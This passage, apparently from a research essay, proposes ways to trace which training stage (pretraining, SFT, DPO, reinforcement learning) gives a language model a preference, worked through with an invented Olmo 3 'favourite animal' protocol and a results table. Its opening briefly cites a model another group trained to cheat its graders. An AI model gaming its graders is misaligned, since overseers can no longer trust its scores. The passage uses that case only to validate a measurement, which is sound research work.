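The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while similar gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat. The researchers also tested the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. The gap was 86 points in an open OpenAI model that another group had trained to cheat its graders, compared with 33 in the original. This makes the measurement credible, but the o3 result still shows only when the gap grew. A second run with a different reward would show whether the reward was responsible.

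Developers could publish useful evidence without releasing weights or data. The most useful would be every stage checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions about tastes, along with the prompts and sampling settings. Developers could also name the models that wrote the SFT answers and judged the preference pairs, and report small-scale runs that skip a stage, repeated with several seeds. A company could offer a service like OLMoTrace for its own models, since only the operator needs access to the full training data. But showing the matching documents would reveal some of that data, so a company might prefer to publish word counts for each stage.

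### A protocol for a favourite animal

Suppose an Olmo 3 assistant names the octopus as its favourite animal 60% of the time. This figure and the thresholds below are invented. Olmo 3 is a good subject because its data and early checkpoints are public. The released Instruct model went through two rounds of SFT, so it is cleaner to train new models from the base with Instruct's data alone. If the model from the full retrained pipeline doesn't show this preference, the most likely cause is the missing round of SFT.

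1. **Write the questions.** Use about 40 wordings, some direct and some indirect, such as choosing an animal for a personal emblem. Add "Name an animal" as a control, because a model that says "octopus" there has a default answer and not necessarily a favourite.
2. **Make the models comparable.** Give every model, including the base, the same few hundred examples of short answers, none of which mentions an animal or a preference. This teaches the form of an answer, as in Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment. Record both sampled answers and the probabilities of 20 animals, and count replies that name no animal separately.
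3. **Train the combinations.** Compare the base, SFT alone, DPO alone, SFT then DPO, and DPO then SFT. Add the reinforcement learning stage to the usual order. Run a few seeds first to see how much they vary, then choose the number of runs.
4. **Change the ingredients.** Have a different model write the SFT answers to the same prompts. Separately, swap the chosen and rejected labels in the DPO data, and replace the judge model in reinforcement learning.

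Before any training, write down what each result would mean.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The base model already says "octopus" at least 50% of the time | Pretraining or midtraining. Test a checkpoint from before midtraining to choose between them |
| The base is below 20%, SFT alone reaches 50%, and new SFT answers bring it back below 20% | SFT |
| SFT alone stays below 20%, DPO alone reaches 50%, and swapped labels remove the effect | DPO |
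| Each alone stays below 20%, but SFT and DPO together reach 50% | The combination, with no division of credit |
| The rate stays below 20% until reinforcement learning, and a new judge model removes the rise | Reinforcement learning |
| The results fall between these thresholds, or the seeds differ as much as the stages | No verdict |

The last step is to look for the responsible data within the stage that the results favour. This means ranking the stage's examples with an activation-based method, retraining without the top 10%, and comparing the result with retraining without a random 10%. Searching for the word "octopus" isn't enough, because a model can pick up a liking for an animal from lists of numbers written by another model that has it. So it is also worth removing all the answers from one source model at a time. If the results favour SFT and none of these removals weakens the preference,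 the next test is to train on the coding examples alone. If the model still picks the octopus, it probably didn't learn the preference from particular SFT examples, and the next thing to check is the assistant-written text in midtraining.
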